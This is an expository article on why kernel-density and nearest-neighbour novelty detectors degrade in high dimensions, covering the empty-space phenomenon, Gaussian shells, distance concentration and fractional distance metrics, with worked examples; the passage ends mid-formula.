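# The curse of dimensionality in novelty detection with kernel density estimates and nearest neighbours

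## How do kernel density and nearest-neighbour novelty detectors work?

Novelty detection is the task of recognising that a new observation is unlike the training data, when all the training data are normal. A detector might monitor the vibrations of a bridge, the traffic on a computer network or the scans from a hospital. *Fast Distance-based Anomaly Detection in Images Using an Inception-like Autoencoder* (2020) gives the usual reasons for training without abnormal examples: labels for them are expensive, and what counts as abnormal changes over time. The related field of outlier detection instead starts from data that already contain anomalies and assumes that they are few.

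The training data are n examples that the detector treats as normal, meaning ordinary rather than Gaussian. From these normal examples, the detector computes a novelty score for any new point, a number that grows as the point becomes less like them. *Distributed Machine Learning in Materials that Couple Sensing, Actuation, Computation and Communication* (2016) calls this number a "novelty indicator". The detector flags points that score above a threshold and accepts the rest, and the points it accepts make up its accepted region.

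A detector can raise a false alarm by flagging an ordinary point, or miss a novelty by accepting a novel point. Raising the threshold gives fewer false alarms and more missed novelties. Zimek (2016), in *On the Evaluation of Unsupervised Outlier Detection*, describes the standard way to judge a score without choosing a threshold, which is to plot the share of outliers caught against the share of ordinary points wrongly flagged, for every possible threshold. The area under that curve equals the chance that a random outlier scores higher than a random ordinary point. Drawing the curve requires known outliers.

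A novelty detector in use has no examples of novelties, so its designer can measure only one of the two errors. To measure false alarms, the designer scores held-out normal examples and sets the threshold so that, say, one in twenty scores above it. *Feature Extraction for Novelty Detection in Network Traffic* (2020) points out that missed novelties can't be counted this way for detectors trained on ordinary network flows. The designer can instead keep the accepted region small, reasoning that a novel point is then less likely to fall inside it. The aim is a tight boundary, meaning an accepted region that contains most normal points and little else.

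### Bumps on the examples

One natural score starts from probability density, which is probability per unit of length (or of area, or of volume, as the data requires). Where the density of normal data is low, a new point deserves suspicion. Nobody knows the true density, so the detector has to estimate it from the examples. A kernel density estimate does this by placing a small bump on every example and averaging the bumps. For a point x and examples x₁ to xₙ, each a list of d numbers, Younes (2025), in *Introduction to Machine Learning*, gives a formula that amounts to this:

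f(x) = (1 / (n hᵈ)) · [ K((x − x₁)/h) + K((x − x₂)/h) + … + K((x − xₙ)/h) ]

The kernel K sets the shape of each bump, and the bandwidth h sets its width. K is usually the Gaussian, K(u) = (2π)^(−d/2) · e^(−|u|²/2), which is highest at zero and falls away smoothly on all sides. Making a bump h times as wide spreads it over hᵈ times the volume, so the formula divides by hᵈ to keep the total probability at one. The exponent d causes most of the problems discussed later.

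The bandwidth h usually matters more than the exact shape of the kernel, according to MathWorld's *Kernel Density Estimation*. If h is too small, the estimate follows random variation in the sample, and if it is too large, the estimate can merge two real peaks into one. Choosing h well is difficult, and it gets harder with more dimensions.

The novelty score is the negative logarithm of the estimated density, −log f(x). The minus sign gives more novel points higher scores. The logarithm doesn't change the ranking of points, and it keeps very small densities within a readable range.

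### Distance to the k-th neighbour

The other classical score, the k-nearest-neighbour distance, does not require a density estimate. It is the distance from a point to its k-th closest normal example, for some small whole number k. Zimek calls it a simple model and credits its use as an outlier score to a 2000 paper by Ramaswamy and colleagues. Classifiers can also use this distance to decline inputs unlike their training data. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of classifiers that can decline inputs, describes a 1985 design that sets the threshold for each class at the largest k-th-neighbour distance found within that class.

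This distance is a density estimate in disguise. The derivation on a line, in a textbook section called *The nearest neighbour method*, takes three steps. If the density near a point is f, then an interval reaching r to either side has length 2r, and one expects about 2r·n·f of the n examples to fall inside it. Now stretch the interval until it contains exactly k examples, and call the reach at that moment r. Setting 2r·n·f equal to k and solving gives f = k/(2rn). In more dimensions the interval becomes a ball, and Devroye and Wagner (1977), in *The Strong Uniform Consistency of Nearest Neighbor Density Estimates*, write the general version as

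f(x) = k / (n V)

where V is the volume of the smallest ball around x that contains k examples. A kernel estimate fixes a width and adds up what falls within it, while the neighbour estimate fixes a count and measures how far it must reach. Since V grows whenever the distance grows, ranking points by distance and ranking them by −log f give the same order. The detector can use the plain distance and never compute a volume.

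On a line, the tails of the density estimate k/(nV) shrink only in proportion to 1/distance, so slowly that the total probability is infinite. The textbook section advises against the estimate for anyone who needs the entire density, but a novelty detector needs only the ranking of points.

### Six readings on a line

Suppose a sensor on a machine has produced six normal readings: 1, 2, 3, 8, 9 and 10, perhaps because the machine has an idle mode and a busy one. The sensor then produces three new readings: 2.5, which is among the low readings; 5.5, which is in the gap between the two groups; and 13, which is higher than all six.

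With k = 2, a point's score is its distance to the second-nearest normal example. The two nearest examples to 2.5 are 2 and 3, both 0.5 away, so its score is 0.5. The nearest to 5.5 are 3 and 8, which give a score of 2.5. The nearest to 13 are 10 and 9, and the distance to 9 gives a score of 4. As in the 1985 design, the threshold is the largest score among the normal examples, each measured against the other five. Here it is 2, which is, for instance, the distance from 1 to its second neighbour, 3. The detector therefore accepts 2.5 and flags 5.5 and 13.

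For the kernel estimate with h = 1, the bumps on 2 and 3 each have height 0.352 at the point 2.5. The bump on 1 adds 0.130, and those on 8, 9 and 10 add almost nothing. Dividing the sum, 0.834, by the six examples gives 0.139, and the negative logarithm of that is the score, 1.97. At 13, only the bump on 10 has a noticeable height, 0.0044, and the score is 7.18. The threshold is again the highest score at any normal example. The table shows the same calculation for a wider and a narrower bump.

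| | Distance, k = 2 | Kernel, h = 3 | Kernel, h = 1 | Kernel, h = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.65 | 1.97 | 2.63 (flagged) |
| Score of 5.5 | 2.5 (flagged) | 2.69 | 5.09 (flagged) | 50.63 (flagged) |
| Score of 13 | 4 (flagged) | 3.57 (flagged) | 7.18 (flagged) | 73.32 (flagged) |
| Threshold | 2 | 2.76 | 2.16 | 1.32 |
| Accepted region | 0 to 4 and 7 to 11 | 1 to 10 | 1 to 3 and 8 to 10 | six slivers, 0.03 long in all |

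With h = 3, the two groups of bumps merge and the detector accepts everything from 1 to 10, including the gap. With h = 1, it accepts only the two stretches where readings have occurred, so 5.5 becomes a novelty. Detecting such gaps is the reason to estimate density locally. *Distributed Machine Learning in Materials* also describes a score that takes less computation, the Mahalanobis squared distance, which fits a single Gaussian to the data and measures how far a point lies from the mean, in units of the data's spread. The mean of the six readings is 5.5, so this score is zero in the middle of the gap and rates that point as the least novel.

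The last column is somewhat misleading. Each example sits under its own bump, and at h = 0.25 that bump supplies nearly all the density there, so the rule accepts a new reading only if it lands almost exactly on an old one. This is why the rule flags 2.5, which looks like a false alarm. A fairer rule scores each example using only the other five bumps, which imitates scoring a new normal reading. The threshold then rises from 1.32 to 9.14, and the accepted region widens to roughly 0 to 4 and 7 to 11. With h = 1, the same rule accepts about 0.15 to 3.85 and 7.15 to 10.85, so narrowing the bumps from 1 to 0.25 does not tighten the accepted region.

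So a smaller bandwidth can tighten the boundary only as far as the spacing of the examples allows. Bumps a quarter of a unit wide are too narrow for readings one unit apart, but they could work with sixty readings spread over the same two stretches.

### What a dimension is

The ambient dimension d is how many numbers it takes to write down one data point. It is 1 for a single sensor reading and higher for most data.

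For a table of measurements, the dimension d is the number of columns. One of the medical tables that Zimek lists for testing detectors has 8 measurements for each of 768 people, so each person is a point in 8-dimensional space. For an image, the simplest choice is one number per pixel and colour channel. A photograph 100 pixels square in three colours is then a point in 30,000 dimensions, though almost nobody would think of it as having 30,000 separate properties. A text embedding is a list of typically hundreds or thousands of numbers that a neural network computes for a passage so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Each number counts as a dimension, though it seldom means anything on its own.

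The number of dimensions therefore depends as much on how something is described as on the thing itself. For example, one of Zimek's datasets is a collection of object photographs that some researchers have represented with 27 numbers per image and others with 27,648.

Both detectors work the same way for any d, except in how they measure distance. They usually use Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences across all coordinates. Every coordinate contributes, relevant or not, and its units affect how much. Changing a weight from kilograms to grams multiplies that column's differences by a thousand, and the column may then dominate the distance. Zimek expects such rescaling to affect results considerably and remarks that papers rarely discuss it.

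### The curse

The phrase "curse of dimensionality" comes from the mathematician Richard Bellman's work on dynamic programming, a method for choosing a sequence of decisions by working out the best result still attainable from each state a system could be in. A state is a list of numbers. The preface to Bellman's 1957 book *Dynamic Programming*, reproduced in part in MacTutor's *Richard Bellman's Books*, suggests position and momentum for a physical system, or stockpiles and production capacities for an economic one. Ellis (2024), in *The Curse of Dimensionality*, finds the phrase in the preface to a 1956 technical report, where Bellman warns that solving a problem is "quite definitely not routine when the number of variables is large".

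The obstacle was computer memory. Bellman and Dreyfus (1959), in *Functional Approximations and Dynamic Programming*, explain that a function of N variables is usually stored by tabulating it on a grid, which has M^N points if each variable takes M values. Computers of the day could easily store a function of one variable and could manage two, but three variables with 100 values each require a million grid points, which was too many. Memory is now cheap enough that a million points is easy to store, but the number of points still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

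The number of normal examples a novelty detector needs grows exponentially with dimension, as the number of memory cells does. Each added dimension multiplies the number of small neighbourhoods in the space, so a fixed set of normal examples leaves more of them empty, including many where normal points could occur. The detector must then either widen its bumps or balls until they also cover novel points, or keep them narrow and raise false alarms on normal points that fall between the examples.

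This problem would disappear with unlimited data. Loftsgaarden and Quesenberry (1965), in *A Nonparametric Estimate of a Multivariate Density Function*, proposed a nearest-neighbour density estimator for data in several dimensions and showed that it converges to the true density. Devroye and Wagner strengthened the result by showing that the largest error anywhere in the space goes to zero if the true density is uniformly continuous and k grows faster than log n but slower than n. Younes shows that the kernel estimate also converges at any given point, provided that h shrinks towards zero while n·hᵈ, roughly the number of examples within reach of one bump, grows without limit.

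Those conditions apply in both 8 and 27,648 dimensions, but they don't specify how large n must be. The requirement on n·hᵈ suggests that n must grow quickly with d, because when h is small, hᵈ falls very fast as d rises. Anyone who wants a tight boundary around the normal examples needs to know how quickly the amount of data required grows with dimension, whether those examples are sensor readings or, as in some proposals for cautious AI concepts, things as complicated as plans.

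## Why is a high-dimensional space almost empty?

If we cut each axis of a space into ten equal parts, a line has 10 cells, a square has 100, and a d-dimensional space has 10^d. If we scatter a million examples uniformly at random over the cells, each cell in five dimensions gets ten examples on average, and almost none is empty. In six dimensions the average is one, and 37% of the cells are empty. In eight dimensions there are a hundred million cells, so at least 99% are empty. Zimek's eight-column medical table has 768 people, so it can occupy at most 768 of those hundred million cells.

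Suppose a crude detector accepts a new point only if its cell contains an example. If n examples fall at random into 10^d equally likely cells, the probability that a given cell is empty is about e^(−n/10^d), which is also the detector's false-alarm rate. With a million examples, the rate is close to zero in five dimensions, 37% in six, 90% in seven and 99% in eight.

In *O nekaterih lastnostih mnogorazsežnih podatkovij*, a Slovenian review of the geometry of high-dimensional data, Kastrin (2023) notes that analysts can rarely collect exponentially more examples as they add variables, and often have only a few dozen however many variables they measure.

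### Neighbourhoods that are not local

The obvious remedy is to use bigger cells, and the trouble is how much bigger they have to be. Take data spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1. A smaller cube inside it, with sides of length s, has volume s^d and so holds that share of the data. To hold a share r of the data, its sides must have length

s = r^(1/d)

If the data are spread uniformly and each variable ranges from 0 to 1, a box that holds 1% of the data needs sides of length 0.01 in one dimension, 0.1 in two and 0.63 in ten. The ten-dimensional box is meant to describe the surroundings of one point, but it covers 63% of the range of every variable. Another point can differ from the one at the centre by nearly a third of the range in all ten variables and still fall inside the box as a neighbour.

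Bourel (2019) points out in *Curse of dimensionality*, a set of lecture notes, that making the box hold a smaller share of the data doesn't help much, because an average over fewer observations is noisier. The sides also shrink very slowly. Reducing the share from 1% to one part in a million only shortens them from 0.63 to 0.25, and the box then holds on average just one example from a sample of a million.

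### Corners and shells

Detectors that use Euclidean distance have balls for neighbourhoods, and balls behave even more strangely than boxes. A ball of radius r in d dimensions has volume

V = π^(d/2) · r^d / Γ(d/2 + 1)

where Γ is the gamma function, which for even d makes the denominator the factorial of d/2. The largest ball that fits inside a cube of side 1 has radius 1/2. It fills 78.5% of a square and 52.4% of an ordinary cube. In ten dimensions it fills π⁵ / (2¹⁰ · 5!), which is 0.25%.

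Most of the volume of a ten-dimensional unit cube lies towards the corners, outside the largest ball that fits in the cube. A point's squared distance from the centre is the sum of ten squared differences, one for each coordinate, and each averages 1/12 when the data are spread evenly over the cube. The sum averages 0.83, so a typical point lies about 0.9 from the centre, while the ball's radius is only 0.5. The cube has 1,024 corners, each 1.58 from the centre. A ball large enough to contain them all has 249 times the volume of the cube, so if a detector accepted every point in this ball, more than 99% of the region it accepted would lie outside the data.

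A high-dimensional ball also has most of its volume near its surface. Shrinking a ball's radius by a fraction ε multiplies its volume by (1 − ε)^d, so the removed shell holds a share 1 − (1 − ε)^d of the volume. The outer 5% of the radius holds 14% of the volume in three dimensions and 99.4% in a hundred. Evenly spread data are as dense at the centre of a ball as anywhere else, so Kastrin's description of the centre as empty is a little misleading. In high dimensions, a point almost never lands near the centre because there is so little volume there.

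### Where Gaussian points lie

Real measurements are seldom spread evenly, and many cluster around an average. The standard Gaussian is the simplest model of this. Its d coordinates are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and the density at a point x is proportional to e^(−|x|²/2), where |x| is the distance from the centre. The density is highest at the centre, but when d is large, hardly any points lie near it.

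The squared distance is a sum, |x|² = x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d². Each term averages 1, the variance of a single coordinate, so the sum averages d. The variance of each term is the average of x₁⁴ minus the square of the average of x₁², which is 3 − 1 = 2. The terms are independent, so their variances add, and the sum has variance 2d and standard deviation √(2d). In a hundred dimensions, the squared distance therefore has mean 100 and standard deviation about 14.

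The distance itself is then close to √d. When the squared distance is near d, a small change in it changes the distance by about 1/(2√d) times as much, so the standard deviation of the distance is roughly √(2d)/(2√d), or 0.71, whatever the dimension. In a hundred dimensions, more than 99% of the points lie between 8 and 12 units from the centre.

A standard Gaussian is densest at its centre, but in high dimensions few of its points lie near it. The chance of a point landing at distance r from the centre is proportional to the density at that distance, which falls as e^(−r²/2), times the surface area of the sphere of radius r, which grows as r^(d−1). This product peaks at r = √(d − 1). The share of points within 1 unit of the centre drops from 68% in one dimension to about one in 5,800 in ten dimensions.

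The tails of a normal distribution also hold more of the probability as the dimension grows. The density is below 1% of its peak where e^(−|x|²/2) < 0.01, or |x|² > 9.21. On a line, only 0.24% of the probability lies in this region. In ten dimensions, where |x|² averages 10, the region holds 51%. The table gives these quantities for several dimensions.

| Dimension d | 1 | 3 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
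| Cells, ten per axis | 10 | 1,000 | 10^10 | 10^20 | 10^100 |
| Side of a sub-cube holding 1% of a uniform cube | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Share of a cube inside its largest ball | 100% | 52% | 0.25% | 0.0000025% | about 10^−70 |
| Share of a ball in the outer 5% of its radius | 5% | 14% | 40% | 64% | 99.4% |
| Share of a Gaussian where density is under 1% of its peak | 0.24% | 2.7% | 51% | 98% | nearly 100% |

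### Scoring points in thin regions

The last row means that most normal points lie where the density is low. A density-based novelty detector must therefore compare low densities with even lower ones, and these are the hardest to estimate from a finite sample.

The simplest kernel density estimate counts the examples within distance 1 of a point. With a million examples from the ten-dimensional standard Gaussian, the expected count around the centre is 172. Random counts fluctuate by about their square root, so the estimate there is off by about 8%. A typical normal point lies about √10 from the centre, where the expected count is 1.7. The error there is about 76%, and the count is zero for roughly one such point in six.

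The problem is worse at the detection threshold. A detector that allows 5% false alarms should set its threshold at the distance that 5% of normal points exceed, which is 4.28 in this example. The expected count at that distance is 0.04, so the detector usually has no examples to count there. A Gaussian kernel would avoid infinite scores because its density is never zero, but the estimate would still depend on the one or two closest examples. A wider ball would contain more examples, but a radius of 1 is already one standard deviation in every direction.

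Another problem would remain however much data the detector had. Suppose it knows the density of a standard hundred-dimensional Gaussian exactly. With 5% false alarms, it accepts everything within 11.15 units of the centre. Only about 0.2% of normal points lie within 8 units, but the detector gives that inner region its lowest novelty scores, with the minimum at the exact centre. A point that was average in all hundred measurements would therefore be accepted, even though it would be very unusual. Keeping the accepted region small does not prevent this, because the inner region makes up only a few parts in 10^15 of the accepted volume.

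### The empty-space phenomenon

Statisticians call this sparseness the empty-space phenomenon. David Scott and James Thompson discussed estimating densities with several variables in a 1983 paper, *Probability Density Estimation in Higher Dimensions*. Thompson returned to the subject in lectures at a 1986 Army conference, published in the U.S. Army Research Office's *Proceedings of the Thirty-Third Conference on the Design of Experiments* (1988).

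The lectures offer a choice between two kinds of information about an unknown density, either a random sample of 100 points or the exact density at 100 evenly spaced mesh points between the 1% and 99% percentiles. With one variable, Thompson expects most people to take the exact values. With four variables, 100 mesh points allow only slightly more than three per axis, and all 100 exact values might be practically zero. Anyone who insists on the mesh will spend most of the time "flailing about in empty space".

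In four dimensions, most points of a regular mesh fall where a Gaussian density is very low. A mesh with the 1st, 50th and 99th percentiles on each axis has 81 points. Moving one coordinate from the middle value to either outer value multiplies the density by 0.067, and 72 of the 81 points have at least two outer coordinates, so their density is less than half a percent of the peak. A random sample does better because its points come mostly from regions where the density is relatively high, and an analyst can explore outwards from them. The 1983 paper did something like this with four-variable remote-sensing data on crops. Its density contours show two well-separated regions at one value of the fourth variable.

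Thompson concludes that the hard part is "knowing where to look" rather than estimating the density at a given point. This is only partly true for novelty detection. A detector doesn't have to search, because the new point sets the location, but it does need examples nearby. The counts of 1.7 and 0.04 are the numbers of examples it would find there.

Some features of a density, such as its peak, remain easy to find in high dimensions. The lectures describe an algorithm by Steven Boswell that finds a peak by starting at some point and repeatedly moving to the average of the k nearest examples. On 100 examples from a Gaussian, the squared error per dimension fell steeply as the dimension rose to five and did not appear to rise after that, in tests up to a hundred dimensions. Finding the peak is not much use to a novelty detector, because so few normal points are near it. Scott's own textbook,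 *Multivariate Density Estimation* (2015), keeps to modest dimensions, and its preface particularly emphasizes data with three and four variables.

### What the numbers assume

The volume formulas hold for any data, but they describe where the data lie only if the data fill the space, evenly for the sub-cube and with independent Gaussian coordinates for the √d radius and the tail shares. Modern data rarely meet that condition. *The Curse of Dimensionality in Data Mining and Time Series Prediction* (Verleysen and François, 2005) starts from the observation that the components of high-dimensional data are not independently distributed.

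As an extreme case, suppose ten sensors always agree with each other, and their shared reading is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Every data point then lies on the diagonal of a ten-dimensional cube. A sub-cube placed on the diagonal holds 1% of the data if its sides are 0.01 long, whereas with independent sensors the sides would have to be 0.63. If each axis is divided into ten intervals, the data occupy only ten of the ten billion cells. Empty space makes detection harder only where normal points could appear. Here it is useful, because a point in any of the empty cells means that the sensors disagree, which is what a detector should flag.

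The Gaussian shell also disappears if all d coordinates equal the same standard Gaussian variable z. The distance from the centre is then √d · |z|. The squared distance still averages d, since that needs only a variance of 1 in each coordinate, but its standard deviation rises from √(2d) to √2 · d. It therefore no longer stays close to its average, and the most likely distance is zero.

Structure can also be an assumption about the shape of the density. Fraiman, Liu and Meloche call the ordinary kernel estimate impractical when there are many variables, because it needs an extremely large number of observations to "fill" the space. They assume that the density depends only on data depth, a measure of how central a point is. For such densities, their estimator converges as fast as a kernel estimate does in one dimension, because examples at the same depth all count towards one estimate, wherever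 they lie.

Most real data lie between ten copies of one reading and ten unrelated readings. A patient's weight and blood pressure, for example, are related, but neither determines the other. For such data, the sub-cube that holds 1% of the examples will have sides between 0.01 and 0.63 long. It is a useful neighbourhood only if its sides are short enough that the examples inside it are similar.

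## When do the nearest and farthest examples become equally far away?

A nearest-neighbour detector can work in a nearly empty space as long as normal points lie closer to the examples than novel points do. In high dimensions, that difference may also disappear. Under some conditions, the nearest example to a point is almost as far away as the farthest, an effect researchers call distance concentration.

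In 1999 a group of database researchers, Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues, in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, proved a condition under which this happens. Take n data points from one distribution and a query point, which for a novelty detector is the new observation, and draw all of them independently. Let D be the distance from the query to a random data point, and let the dimension d grow while n stays the same. The condition concerns the relative variance, which is the variance of a quantity divided by the square of its mean. If the relative variance of D^p goes to zero for some positive power p, then for every ε > 0

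P( Dmax ≤ (1 + ε) · Dmin ) → 1

where Dmin and Dmax are the distances to the nearest and farthest data points.

Let V be D^p divided by its mean, so V has mean 1 and its variance is the relative variance of D^p. By Chebyshev's inequality, V lies more than δ away from 1 with probability at most Var(V)/δ². The probability that this happens for any of the n data points is therefore at most n·Var(V)/δ², which goes to zero with Var(V) because n is constant. Otherwise, every value lies between 1 − δ and 1 + δ, and the largest D^p is at most (1 + δ)/(1 − δ) times the smallest. Taking the p-th root and choosing δ small enough gives the result. Beyer and colleagues use limit theorems instead of Chebyshev's inequality, and their printed version drops the power p halfway through, an error that taking the p-th root corrects. The argument doesn't depend on geometry, so D can be any non-negative quantity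 and d need not be a number of dimensions.

### Gaussian points and a 50-dimensional cube

Two independent points from a standard Gaussian in d dimensions differ in each coordinate by a Gaussian amount with variance 2. The square of that difference has mean 2 and variance 8, so the squared distance between the points has mean 2d and variance 8d. Its relative variance is 8d/(2d)² = 2/d, which goes to zero as d grows, so the theorem applies.

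The distance between two points drawn from a standard Gaussian in d dimensions averages about √(2d), while its standard deviation stays at about 1 as d grows. The distances therefore concentrate around their mean in relative terms, with a standard deviation of about 1/√(2d) of the mean, which is 22% in ten dimensions, 7% in a hundred and 2% in a thousand.

A large sample still contains some unusually near and far points. With a million examples in a thousand dimensions, a typical query is about 40.5 from its nearest example and about 48.9 from its farthest, a ratio of 1.2.

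Pestov (2008), in *Lower Bounds on Performance of Metric Tree Indexing Schemes for Exact Similarity*, reports distances for 10,000 points spread uniformly at random in a 50-dimensional cube of side 1. Across 2,000 random queries, the median distance to the nearest point was 1.97, while the average distance between two points was 2.87. That average is close to the theoretical root-mean-square distance of √(50/6) ≈ 2.89, since two uniform coordinates have a mean squared difference of 1/6. The nearest of the 10,000 points was thus typically more than two-thirds as far away as an average one. On a line, it would typically be about a ten-thousandth as far away as an average one.

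### How soon the contrast disappears

The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so Beyer and colleagues simulated a million data points and averaged the ratio of farthest to nearest distance over 1,000 queries. For uniform data, the ratio was around ten million in one dimension. It fell by six orders of magnitude by ten dimensions and was only four by twenty. They say the problem begins at 10 to 15 dimensions in one passage and at 10 to 20 in another. But a ratio of four is still some way from equality, and a query at that ratio still has a recognisable nearest neighbour.

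Correlation between the coordinates did not always keep the ratio from falling. In one simulation, each coordinate was half the previous one plus a new random amount, so every pair of coordinates was correlated, yet the ratio fell almost exactly as it did for independent coordinates. In another, the points lay on a two-dimensional plane inside the larger space, and the ratio behaved as it does in one or two dimensions, however many coordinates the points had.

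Another test used colour histograms of about 13,500 images, compressed from 256 to 64 dimensions. For 15% of queries, at least half of the images lay within three times the distance to the nearest one. For 50% of queries, at least half lay within three times the distance to the tenth-nearest. The contrast between near and far images is much weaker than in two or three dimensions, but for most queries the nearest image was still much closer than most of the others.

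All these results keep the number of points n fixed as the dimension d grows, but someone building a detector may be able to collect more examples. Giannella (2009), in *New Instability Results for High Dimensional Nearest Neighbor Search*, studied what happens when n grows with d. For data that fill a unit cube without extreme peaks of density, the distances still concentrate if n grows more slowly than exponentially. If n exceeds (4(1 + ε))^d, then for all but a small set of queries, the farthest point stays more than 1 + ε times as far away as the nearest with a probability that does not vanish. With ε = 0.1, that means 2.7 million points in ten dimensions and about 10^32 in fifty. Fewer points may be enough, but for such data the number needed must still grow exponentially with d.

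### Data that keep their contrast

Beyer and colleagues describe the extreme exception, in which all coordinates are equal, like the ten agreeing sensors of the previous section. Adding coordinates then only multiplies every distance by the same factor.

Distances can concentrate even when each coordinate matters less than the one before. Beyer and colleagues show that this happens when the i-th coordinate is an independent Gaussian with variance 1/i, because the sum of 1/i grows without limit. The concentration is extremely slow. In a thousand dimensions, the standard deviation of the distance is still about 12% of its mean, compared with 2% when all coordinates have equal variance. Getting down to 2% would take about 10^17 coordinates. If the variances are 1/i² instead, their sum is finite and the distances never concentrate.

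The most realistic exception is clustered data. If the data form tight groups and the query falls inside one, the members of that group are about equally near and everything else is farther away. Bennett, Fayyad and Geiger (1999), in *Density-Based Indexing for Approximate Nearest-Neighbor Queries*, proved a version of this for mixtures of Gaussians, where distances within a cluster concentrate around one value and distances between clusters around a larger one. The two therefore separate more cleanly as the dimension grows.

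For distances within and between clusters to stay proportionally different, the centres have to move apart at least in proportion to √d as the dimension d rises. If two clusters have standard deviation 1 and centres √d apart, the squared distance averages 2d within a cluster and 3d between them. In a thousand dimensions, the distances are about 44.7 and 54.8, each with a spread of about 1. Bennett and colleagues tested an index that looks first in the query's own cluster, using ten well-separated Gaussians in 10 to 500 dimensions. For all 250 queries at each dimension, the two nearest neighbours were in the first cluster it read. When they kept the centres only two standard deviations apart, the index had to read more of the data as the dimension rose.

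Beyer and colleagues warn that a query outside every cluster loses this protection, because the clusters may be about equally far away. That matters for a search engine, which must return the best match. A novelty detector has an easier task, because it only has to check whether the nearest cluster is farther away than it usually is for a normal point. In the thousand-dimensional example, a point from an unknown third cluster, as far from the other two as they are from each other, would lie about 54.8 from all the examples, and the detector would flag it easily.

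### The converse, and shared causes

The 1999 theorem leaves open whether distances can concentrate while the relative variance stays above zero. In *When Is ‘Nearest Neighbor’ Meaningful* (2009), Durrant and Kabán argue that if the ratio of farthest to nearest distance goes to 1, the relative variance must go to zero, provided that the sample is large enough for the mean of D^p to lie between its smallest and largest observed values. A relative variance that stays above zero would then guarantee that the ratio does not go to 1.

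The last step of the proof needs one more assumption. It infers that the variance of D^p/E[D^p] converges to 0 because this ratio converges to 1 in probability, but rare extreme distances can keep the variance from vanishing. For example, if almost all distances are close to 1 but one in d is as large as √d, the variance stays near 1. A sample of fixed size will still almost never contain an extreme distance once d is large, so its distances look equal. This cannot happen if no distance exceeds some fixed multiple of the mean, which is true for most bounded measurements.

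More usefully, Durrant and Kabán also describe data that keep their contrast. In a linear latent variable model, a few hidden factors drive all the coordinates, and each coordinate adds its own noise. For example, a patient's general health might influence a hundred blood measurements. If a single Gaussian factor moves every coordinate equally, and the noise in each coordinate has the same variance as the factor, their formula gives a relative variance of the squared distance that approaches 0.5 as coordinates are added. For a thousand independent Gaussian coordinates, it is 0.002.

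A shared factor must affect a constant share of the coordinates to keep distances from concentrating. If it affects only about √d of them, its contribution to the distances becomes negligible next to the accumulated noise of the rest, and the distances concentrate. Adding measurements that share no cause with the others therefore reduces the contrast between the nearest and farthest examples, but adding correlated measurements does not necessarily do so.

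They also dispute the conjecture that concentration can be prevented only when there are few hidden factors. In a simulation, the number of factors grew with the number of coordinates, and the contrast persisted. This is less surprising than it sounds because they drew every weight between 0 and 3, so all the coordinates rise and fall with the sum of the factors, which supplies about three-quarters of the signal. When the factors are independent and their weight vectors are at right angles to each other, no such common direction exists and the distances do concentrate.

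### Does another distance help?

Euclidean distance belongs to a family that raises each coordinate difference to a power k, adds up the results and takes the k-th root:

L_k(x, y) = ( |x₁ − y₁|^k + … + |x_d − y_d|^k )^(1/k)

With k = 2 this is Euclidean distance, and with k = 1 it is Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences. Values below 1 give fractional distances, which Aggarwal, Hinneburg and Keim proposed as a remedy for concentration in their 2001 paper *On the Surprising Behavior of Distance Metrics in High Dimensional Space*.

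The relative contrast is the gap Dmax − Dmin divided by Dmin. For independent coordinates, the gap changes in proportion to d^(1/k − 1/2), so as d increases it grows for Manhattan distance (k = 1), levels off for Euclidean distance (k = 2) and shrinks for k = 3 and above. The distances themselves grow as d^(1/k), so the relative contrast falls as 1/√d for every k. For uniform data, the choice of k changes only a constant factor, √(1/(2k + 1)). The table shows the effect of this constant.

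| Power k | Gap Dmax − Dmin grows as | Relative contrast, Euclidean = 1 | Euclidean dimension with the same contrast as this distance at d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | d^1.5 | 1.58 | 40 |
| 1 | d^0.5 | 1.29 | 60 |
| 2 | constant | 1 | 100 |
| 3 | d^−0.17 | 0.85 | 140 |

Even as the exponent k approaches zero, distances in a hundred dimensions concentrate at least as much as Euclidean distances in twenty. These figures slightly overstate the benefit of small k because the analysis places the query at a corner of the cube. For a query inside the cube, a similar calculation gives Manhattan distance only about a fifth more contrast than Euclidean distance.

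The advantage is small but consistent. With ten random points, Aggarwal and colleagues found that Manhattan distance gave more contrast than Euclidean distance in 85% of trials in two dimensions and 98% in a hundred dimensions. They also report that fractional distances improve k-means, a standard clustering method. But Giannella's result on slowly growing samples holds for every positive power, including fractional ones. Ting and Zhu (2021), in *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel*, list fractional distances among the remedies that nobody has shown to break the curse. Durrant and Kabán cite evidence that careless remedies can do harm.

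Higher contrast also doesn't guarantee better neighbours, because changing the distance exponent k changes which points count as near. Suppose one new point differs from an example by 10 in a single coordinate, and another differs by 0.1 in each of a hundred coordinates. Both are at Manhattan distance 10 from the example. Their Euclidean distances are 10 and 1, and their distances with k = 1/2 are 10 and 1,000. In this case, Euclidean distance is better for detecting a single failed sensor, and the fractional distance is better for detecting slight drift across all sensors.

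### Is concentration the right test?

Distances concentrate when their spread is small relative to their mean. But a detector's ability to flag a novel point depends on how far the point's score is above the scores of normal points, relative to the spread of those scores.

In the earlier example of a million Gaussian points in a thousand dimensions, suppose a new point comes from the same distribution, except that every measurement is half a standard deviation higher. This shift would go unnoticed in a single measurement. Together, the shifts add 250 to the average squared distance, and the nearest example is about 43.1 away instead of 40.5. That is only 6% farther, but the nearest distances of normal points have a standard deviation of only about half a unit, so the new point's nearest distance is almost five standard deviations above their average. The detector catches it nearly every time,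 although the distances have concentrated. A shift of five standard deviations in only one measurement would add just 25 to the average squared distance, and the detector would usually miss it.

Vandaele, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *The Curse Revisited*, turn this idea into a theorem. They treat each observation as a true point plus independent noise in every coordinate, and count distances as meaningful if the observed neighbours are the true ones. Let y be truly closer to x than z is, and let G be the gap in the true squared distances, |x − z|² − |x − y|². In high dimensions, the probability that x still appears closer to y after the noise is about

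Φ( G / √( 2d(μ + 3σ⁴) + … ) )

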